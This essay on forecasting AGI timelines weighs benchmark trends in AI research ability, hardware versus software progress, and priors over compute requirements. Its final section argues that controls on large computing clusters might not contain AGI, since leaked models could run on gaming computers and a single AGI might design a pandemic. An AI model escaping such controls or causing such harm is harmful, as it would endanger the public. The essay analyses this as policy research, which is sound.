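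The score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computation to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03.

In these scores, the multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. A one-year forecast that extended the old trend would give a gain of 1.8 times, while the new pace gives 16 times, so the forecast would be off by nearly one order of magnitude. The multiplier measures the efficiency of experiments, not the computation needed to train a model, but that efficiency is one of the things that drive software progress.

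The quality of the models' final results shows no such break and doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two measures may differ because improvements come slowly late in a run. When an expert spends the last 20 hours on a small improvement, a model that is only slightly better can reach the same result in half the time.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict the results of experiments. This bears directly on the objection about scarce computation, because a researcher who already knows the answer can skip the experiment. Models had closed about half of the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. If the trend continues, they will close 90 per cent of it by about October 2030.

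The test leaves out much of what real research involves. The models received a quick and reliable score of their progress, and when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four of the problems, two models' multipliers fell by about half. The models were also worse than the best people at judging whether an improvement was real or luck. In 540 final submissions, the researchers found many combinations and some modifications of known methods, but no inventions. This is a reason to doubt that the trend is strong evidence about paradigm shifts, though only 8 per cent of the human submissions went beyond combining or tuning known methods, and none of those was an invention either.

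TasteVal also doesn't cover choosing which research problem to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the researchers agreed with one another about 77 per cent of the time.

Even so, including the measured trend changes forecasts substantially. Jaffe and Sherburn added it to a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assuming that the unmeasured parts of research ability improve equally fast. The model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and its estimate of the chance that better research judgement alone would make progress accelerate rose from 51 to 88 per cent.

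They made a similar calculation with an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directs all experiments and no research money goes to people, software progress sustains itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham's team considers reasonable. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and under none of them if experiments take more than about 30 per cent of the budget.

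## Using hardware trends in a forecast when software is uncertain

A forecaster who can't tell how fast software will improve still has good records of hardware trends. Carl Shulman, whom Steiner was arguing with, thinks hardware deserves most of the attention in an AGI forecast.

### Shulman's case for putting hardware first

In Shulman's account, AI progress depends on computation, human work on software, and time. Over the history of the field, computation has grown by many orders of magnitude, but human work on software has grown by only a few. Hardware also drives part of software progress, because researchers with more computation can run more experiments and adopt methods that are only worthwhile on large machines. Shulman would include all three in a forecast but give computation "pride of place", since it has changed the most. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about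 the future of AI* defends a similar position.

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman said that the computation used for machine learning had grown by perhaps 24 orders of magnitude since 1952, with a little over half of that growth before 2010. If 13 of those orders came before 2010, computation grew by about 0.22 orders of magnitude a year until then and about 0.85 a year afterwards, which fits his remark that growth had become four times as fast.

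Vanessa Kosoy objected that slow growth in labour doesn't mean slow growth in software. Researchers add to a stock of knowledge, so a team of constant size can keep improving the software. The modest growth in labour therefore doesn't limit the size of the gap Steiner had in mind.

Shulman accepted that history alone couldn't separate the effects of the two inputs if they had always grown together. He relied on experiments with old and new programs, on what happened when Dennard scaling ended and when researchers began using graphics chips, and on data about how well computation and labour predict the results of individual papers. In his reading, hardware contributed more orders of magnitude of improvement than software. The chess experiments support this at the playing strength of 1995 but not at the playing strength of 2015.

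### Ruling out extreme requirements

Shulman also uses hardware to rule out very high and very low estimates of what AGI needs. At the high end, he thinks engineers should need much less computation than evolution used. Evolution produced the same fatal mutations billions of times, selected for many things besides intelligence, and lost nearly everything an animal had learned when it died. A programmer can avoid all of this with simple changes.

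At the low end, he doubts that anyone could build AGI with the computation a fruit fly's brain performs in a minute. He admits that calculators are an exception to this kind of reasoning, since they do arithmetic with a tiny fraction of an insect brain's computation. They can do this because electronic circuits are fast and reliable at long chains of exact steps, but he does not expect that advantage to extend to everything a mind does.

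A commenter who defended Yudkowsky accepted the upper limit in principle but not the lower one. The commenter argued that evolution didn't make insect brains generally intelligent, but evolution is a poor designer, so its failure is weak evidence about what a good designer could do with the same resources. The commenter agreed that a hundred neurons must be too few for AGI but was unsure about an insect-sized brain.

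This weakness at the low end matters for Steiner's claim. A known method that works, however wastefully, sets an upper limit on the hardware needed. Setting a lower limit would require showing that no undiscovered method could work with less. Hardware comparisons can therefore rule out some of the most pessimistic forecasts more convincingly than they can rule out a very large software gain.

### Hanson's explanation for similar rates of progress

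In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson looked for a common cause to explain why hardware and algorithms had improved at similar rates. He found the similarity odd because large companies with huge factories make chips, while many small groups who watch and copy one another develop algorithms.

Hanson's preferred explanation for why hardware and algorithms improve at similar rates was that people always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but lack the computing power to explore most of them. When hardware improves, they can test more ideas, and some turn out to work. The fact that both are digital technologies doesn't seem to be enough to explain the similarity, because many other digital technologies improve more slowly. Better programming tools help both kinds of engineer, but people in the two fields don't usually give those tools much of the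 credit. New algorithms might also make each generation of chips possible, though Hanson had not heard chip designers describe their work that way.

He later added another way for hardware to cause software progress. People may already know a better algorithm that has too much overhead for the machines they own. Suppose a simple method takes n^2 steps and a better one takes 1,000 × n. On a problem of size 100, the simple method needs 10,000 steps and the better one needs 100,000. At size 10,000, the simple method needs 100 million and the better one needs 10 million. Programmers with small machines are right to use the simple method, and they switch once their machines can handle larger problems.

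If better algorithms already exist, a forecaster can calculate when each will become worth using. If faster machines only help people search for new ones, she can at best predict the average pace of improvement, and a single search might produce a very large gain.

Hanson's explanation led him to favour public funding for hardware research over algorithm research, since the algorithms would follow anyway. It also made him doubt that self-improving algorithms could achieve huge gains by themselves.

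However, the coincidence he set out to explain may be partly due to which problems people study. Sherry and Thompson found that about half of their algorithm families had improved little or not at all, even though researchers working on them had access to the same faster computers. This suggests that faster hardware isn't enough to produce software gains, though it may be necessary for many of them.

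### Testing the lockstep view

Hanson's explanation is close to the lockstep view. In the strict form of that view, each software advance arrives a predictable time after the hardware that makes it useful. Four kinds of evidence could support or undermine the lockstep view.

Modern chess engines and SAT solvers beat their predecessors even on machines from the 1990s, although their advantage is often smaller there. This counts against the view that new software is only an adaptation to new hardware. If it were, it should lose most of its advantage on an old computer.

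In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computation each had taken to develop. Among the innovations that took significant resources, this amount doubled every year. But researchers could still have developed half of the 36 if each had been limited to the total computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips.

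Both sides can cite this result, because half of the innovations did not need large machines and the other half needed more than the limit allowed. The count also doesn't measure how much computation each innovation saves. The Transformer accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and its inventors trained their largest version on eight chips in three and a half days. In that case, testing the most valuable idea took little computation, although its full benefit appeared only on much larger machines.

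The timing of the move to the Chinchilla rule fits well with the view that software advances in lockstep with hardware. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes points out that finding the mistake in the old rule took many expensive training runs, and that researchers corrected it fairly soon after it began to matter. As another example, Epoch AI says that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would plausibly have been a waste of time. Go is a counterexample, because its programmers waited about six years for a method that could use faster machines.

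Hanson predicted that algorithms that work one step at a time would improve more slowly, because the chips suited to them had stopped getting much faster, while algorithms that can use many processors at once would keep their pace. The success of neural networks on parallel chips and the slowdown in linear programming after the early 2000s fit this prediction. But Stockfish, a chess engine whose search is hard to divide among processors, improved faster between 2013 and 2021 than chess engines had over the previous two decades. Hanson's explanation could still be right, because developers can play thousands of test games on many processors at once, even if each game runs on only one.

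A slowdown in the growth of AI computation would provide a stronger test of the lockstep view. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* applies a model of AI progress to OpenAI's projection of its own computing power. In that model, AI reaches 80 per cent reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. If growth in computation slows as projected and AI still reaches that level on the original trend, that will be strong evidence against the lockstep view.

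There is already a little evidence of this kind. Epoch AI observed in 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in the computation used to train them, and it thinks better data is the most likely explanation. But AI companies' total computing power was still growing, so they could run more experiments and generate more training data even if their largest training runs stayed the same size.

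The strict lockstep view is therefore probably wrong, but the weaker view that more computation helps researchers find and use better methods has good support. A forecaster can reasonably expect software progress to slow somewhat if hardware progress does, but can't predict the date or size of the next software advance from chip prices.

### Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's report without relying on the lockstep view. He thought Yudkowsky had mistaken a rough upper limit for a prediction of how people would build AGI.

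Suppose that training an enormous neural network with roughly today's methods would produce AGI, given enough computation. Once somebody can afford to do that, they may do it, or they may already have found a cheaper method. A paradigm shift could make AGI arrive before that date, but it is no reason to expect AGI later. On this reading, even a software gain of twenty orders of magnitude doesn't contradict Cotra's calculation, because it would only make AGI arrive sooner.

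Cotra called the result a central estimate, not an upper limit, because other obstacles could cause delay. She expected her model to overestimate the probability in the near term, since developers might have enough computation before they had the necessary data, testing or regulatory approval, and to underestimate it in the long term, because by then somebody would probably have found an entirely different method.

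The upper limit depends on the assumption that the brute-force method works at all, which Yudkowsky thought was probably false. He suspected GPT-3's design, scaled up to Cotra's sizes, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to that design would be a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it.

Later progress favours Karnofsky on this point. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* cites research which found that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Neural networks descended from the GPT design did not level off where Yudkowsky expected. But developers also changed how they trained these networks, so his prediction about the exact design of 2020 remains untested.

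Karnofsky also answered the comparison with a brain's 20 watts. He would take a forecast based on electrical power seriously if AI had improved steadily as its power use rose, and if it had reached insect-like abilities at about the power of an insect's brain. He thought this was roughly true of computation but not of power. This correlation gives some reason to use computation as a guide, but it doesn't establish how much computation AGI needs.

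One commenter replied that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in very different ways, so the amount of computation one needed tells us little about how much the other will need. Karnofsky answered that his argument assumed only that people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, in which case evolution's total is more than enough. He added that, in Cotra's model, even a requirement as large as evolution's implied about a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI this century.

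Another commenter, who had worked on tests for language models, objected that computation may not be the main obstacle. Developers also need data or simulated environments from which a model can learn the right skills, the commenter argued, and nobody knew whether existing text contained enough information. GPT-3 was a lucky case because people had already written huge amounts of text for other reasons. Karnofsky found this objection stronger than Yudkowsky's.

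Daniel Kokotajlo thought that money would mostly solve this problem. A company that spent $10 billion on a single training run could spend another $1 billion to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to build training environments and collect data. The commenter thought this worked for easy kinds of data, such as translations, but not necessarily for the skills that would transform the economy. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data, including environments in which models practise tasks. If data does become the limit, hardware could pass the requirement in Cotra's model without leading to AGI.

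### A forecast with perfect hardware data

Suppose that a forecaster has none of these doubts about hardware. She knows that AGI needs ten orders of magnitude more computation than the largest current training run, if she uses today's software. She also knows that physical computation in the largest runs will grow 3.6 times a year, the recent pace. If h is the yearly growth in hardware and s is the yearly software gain, then

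years until AGI = 10 / (log10 h + log10 s)

At 3.6 times a year, hardware covers 0.56 orders of magnitude each year. The forecast then depends on what she assumes about software.

| Software gain per year | Sudden drop in the requirement | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18 |
| 1.3 times | None | 15 |
| 3 times | None | 9.7 |
| 4.5 times | None | 8.3 |
| 10 times | None | 6.4 |
| 1.3 times | 6 orders of magnitude in year three | 6 |

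Cotra assumes a rate of 1.3, and the estimate by Ho and colleagues rounds to 3. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives a rate of about 4.5, at which software would account for roughly half of all progress. Epoch AI's best guess is 10.

In the last row, slow and steady progress covers two orders of magnitude in three years. Then a new method cuts the requirement by another six. The remaining two take three more years. If the method had cut the requirement by eight orders, AGI would have been possible at once. Six orders is close to the difference between Cotra's medians for evolution and for a medium-horizon neural network, so it isn't an absurd size for a change of method, though no measured advance in neural networks comes near it.

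Before year three, the forecaster has no sign that her 15-year forecast is wrong. Her hardware figures are perfect, and the software trend has continued exactly as she expected. Her forecast is off by nine years because of an event that did not appear in either record.

Hardware still matters a great deal in this example. If it had not grown, the same six-order discovery and the same slow software progress would have brought AGI after 35 years instead of six. Because hardware grows, a discovery can also bring AGI near without closing the entire gap.

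Errors about hardware also matter, but less than these errors about software. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports in 2026 that total computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. The largest training run can't grow faster than total capacity forever, so its growth of 3.6 times a year may not last. If she used 2.6 instead and kept software progress at 3 times a year, her forecast would move from 9.7 years away to 11.2.

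### Spreading belief over twenty orders of magnitude

Nobody knows the size of the gap, so Shulman starts from a range. In the interview, he said that in the 2000s he would have spread his probability fairly evenly across requirements such as 10^25, 10^30 and 10^35 operations. He would then have lowered the probability of AGI in the next five or ten years, because nothing at the time looked close to it.

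Before considering more specific evidence, a forecaster can start with a flat prior, which gives each order of magnitude equal probability. Suppose the compute needed for AGI with today's software lies somewhere in the next twenty orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, developers cover 5 per cent of that range each year. The flat prior then implies a 5 per cent chance of reaching AGI in the first year and a 50 per cent chance within ten.

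| Source of the pace | Orders of magnitude per year | Chance in the first year | Years to cover half the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation for machine learning, 1952–2010 | 0.22 | 1.1% | 45 |
| Hardware at 3.6 times a year, no software progress | 0.56 | 2.8% | 18 |
| Hardware at 3.6 times, software at 3 times | 1.03 | 5.2% | 10 |

This is why Shulman expects a high chance of AGI while spending on computation is rising rapidly, because developers are trying out possible requirements several times faster than they used to. He expects the yearly chance to fall if the increase ends. Suppose ten years pass without AGI, leaving ten orders of magnitude of possible requirements to try. If the pace stayed the same, the chance for the next year would be 10 per cent. If hardware stopped growing and software kept improving threefold each year, it would be about 5 per cent, and lower still if software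 also slowed.

The pace of compute growth does not help the forecaster locate the requirement within the range. If compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, AGI becomes possible in year three if it needs three more orders of magnitude, and in year seventeen if it needs seventeen. For the first three years, the charts of chip prices, spending and training runs could be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, she needs other evidence, such as what the latest models can do.

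A failure to reach AGI provides some evidence, but only about the methods people have tried. If five years pass without AGI, a forecaster can rule out the first five of her twenty orders of magnitude of computation for today's software and spread her belief over the other fifteen. A much better method might still need less computation than the runs that failed.

A forecaster can include surprise software breakthroughs in the calculation. Suppose that each year has a one in ten chance of a discovery that cuts the hardware requirement by six orders of magnitude. Expected progress in the first year rises from 1 order to 1.6, and the chance of AGI that year rises from 5 per cent to 8. So uncertainty about software breakthroughs is a reason to expect AGI sooner, as well as to make the forecast vaguer. However, the one in ten is a guess, and hardware records can't improve it.

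The forecaster also chooses how wide to make the range. If she allowed forty orders of magnitude instead of twenty, the probability she assigns to AGI in the first year would halve. The estimate from evolution is therefore useful even if nobody ever re-runs evolution, because it gives her a reason to limit the range.

### Kokotajlo's twelve extra orders of magnitude

Kokotajlo's thought experiment, which imagines giving people with the ideas of 2020 about 10^35 FLOP, is one way to narrow the range. It is easier to reason about than AGI's compute requirement in general, because one can describe particular projects and ask whether any would work.

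The experiment covers the twelve orders of magnitude above AlphaStar's training run. If the probability of success is spread evenly over them, Kokotajlo's 90 per cent becomes 7.5 per cent per order and Cotra's 50 per cent becomes 4.2 per cent. If effective compute grew by one order a year from 2020, the chance of transformative AI by 2030 would be 75 per cent on Kokotajlo's answer and 42 per cent on Cotra's. A forecast for the next few years therefore depends heavily on an opinion about a computer that cannot be built.

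Whether 10^35 FLOP would be enough for AGI matters to a forecast even if nobody can afford that much computation. In the discussion of Karnofsky's reply, a commenter illustrated this with an imaginary ban on AI experiments more than ten times larger than today's biggest. If somebody then proved that a hundred times today's computation would produce human-level AI, people should expect AGI sooner, even though the ban rules out that experiment, because a decade of research could plausibly reduce the requirement from a hundred times to ten.

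Another commenter thought the example worked only because the difference was small. Programmers often make a method ten times more efficient. When they reduce the computation needed by twenty orders of magnitude, they have usually switched to a different kind of method, and the amount the old one needed is no longer a useful guide. For example, knowing how many operations it takes to find a determinant by cofactor expansion wouldn't help anyone guess how many it takes by elimination.

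A defender of the flat prior replied that the existence of any working method, however slow, is often an important sign that people can solve a problem. If a person knows only that a quantity lies between two very different numbers, spreading belief evenly over the orders of magnitude between them is a reasonable start. The critic said he had no intuition that the compute requirements of algorithms behave this way. Neither side had data on how the compute requirements of first and best methods are distributed, so the even spread remains an assumption. It is easier to accept for Kokotajlo's twelve orders of magnitude than for a range that extends to evolution.

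The thought experiment also assumes that people could find suitable data and environments for their enormous machines, and it describes only the methods of 2020. Even if Kokotajlo is right that 10^35 FLOP would have been enough, software progress and paradigm shifts could reduce the requirement to almost any lower figure.

### Why controlling large computing clusters might not contain AGI

Governments might try to control AGI by monitoring the few companies that own very large computing clusters. Whether this works depends on how much hardware AGI needs once the software is good. Byrnes thinks an expensive gaming computer from 2023 could probably run an AGI. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gives an 85 per cent chance that a gaming computer sold in 2033 could do so at a fifth of human speed or faster.

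The graphics card he has in mind had reportedly sold about 130,000 units when he wrote, mostly to individuals. If he is right, anyone with a copy of the software could run an AGI at home, and only extraordinary surveillance could prevent it. It would then matter little in practice whether Yudkowsky is also right that a 1995 computer would be enough.

Regulators might hope to control training instead, since it usually takes far more computation than running the trained model, but Byrnes doubts that this will remain true. A person takes about 20 years to become a competent engineer, so a brain performs about 20 times as much computation in learning the job as in doing it for a year. He contrasts this ratio with Karnofsky's estimate for AI of several hundred million.

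At 10^14 FLOP/s, one year of work takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. With Byrnes's ratio, training would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than AlphaStar used. A single gaming computer would need 20 years, but 240 of them could finish in a month if they could share the work efficiently. With a ratio of 300 million, training would take about 10^30 FLOP, which only a huge and conspicuous cluster could provide. A legal limit set between those two training figures would stop only the larger project.

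Even if training needs a large cluster, Byrnes expects somebody would eventually leak a finished model. Others could then modify it with much less computation than its developers used to train it.

Byrnes doubts that responsible organisations could protect everyone else by running more capable AIs on large clusters than home computers can run. A von Neumann-level AGI on one computer might be able to design a pandemic even if more capable systems exist elsewhere, and the owners of those systems might not use them for defence. As a comparison, he notes that governments have failed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though they have far more resources than any single laboratory.

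The first AGIs might also be so inefficient that they need the world's largest clusters, in which case controls on those clusters could delay them. Byrnes doesn't think anyone can count on this, because many more people experiment on small machines, and one of them could discover a much more efficient kind of method. Barnett similarly concludes that limits on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

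Steady software progress would weaken a fixed limit even without such a discovery. If software efficiency tripled every year, the computation needed to train a given model would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years. To keep a limit of 10^26 FLOP equally strict, regulators would have to lower it to about 2 × 10^21 FLOP over that period, which is about twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.
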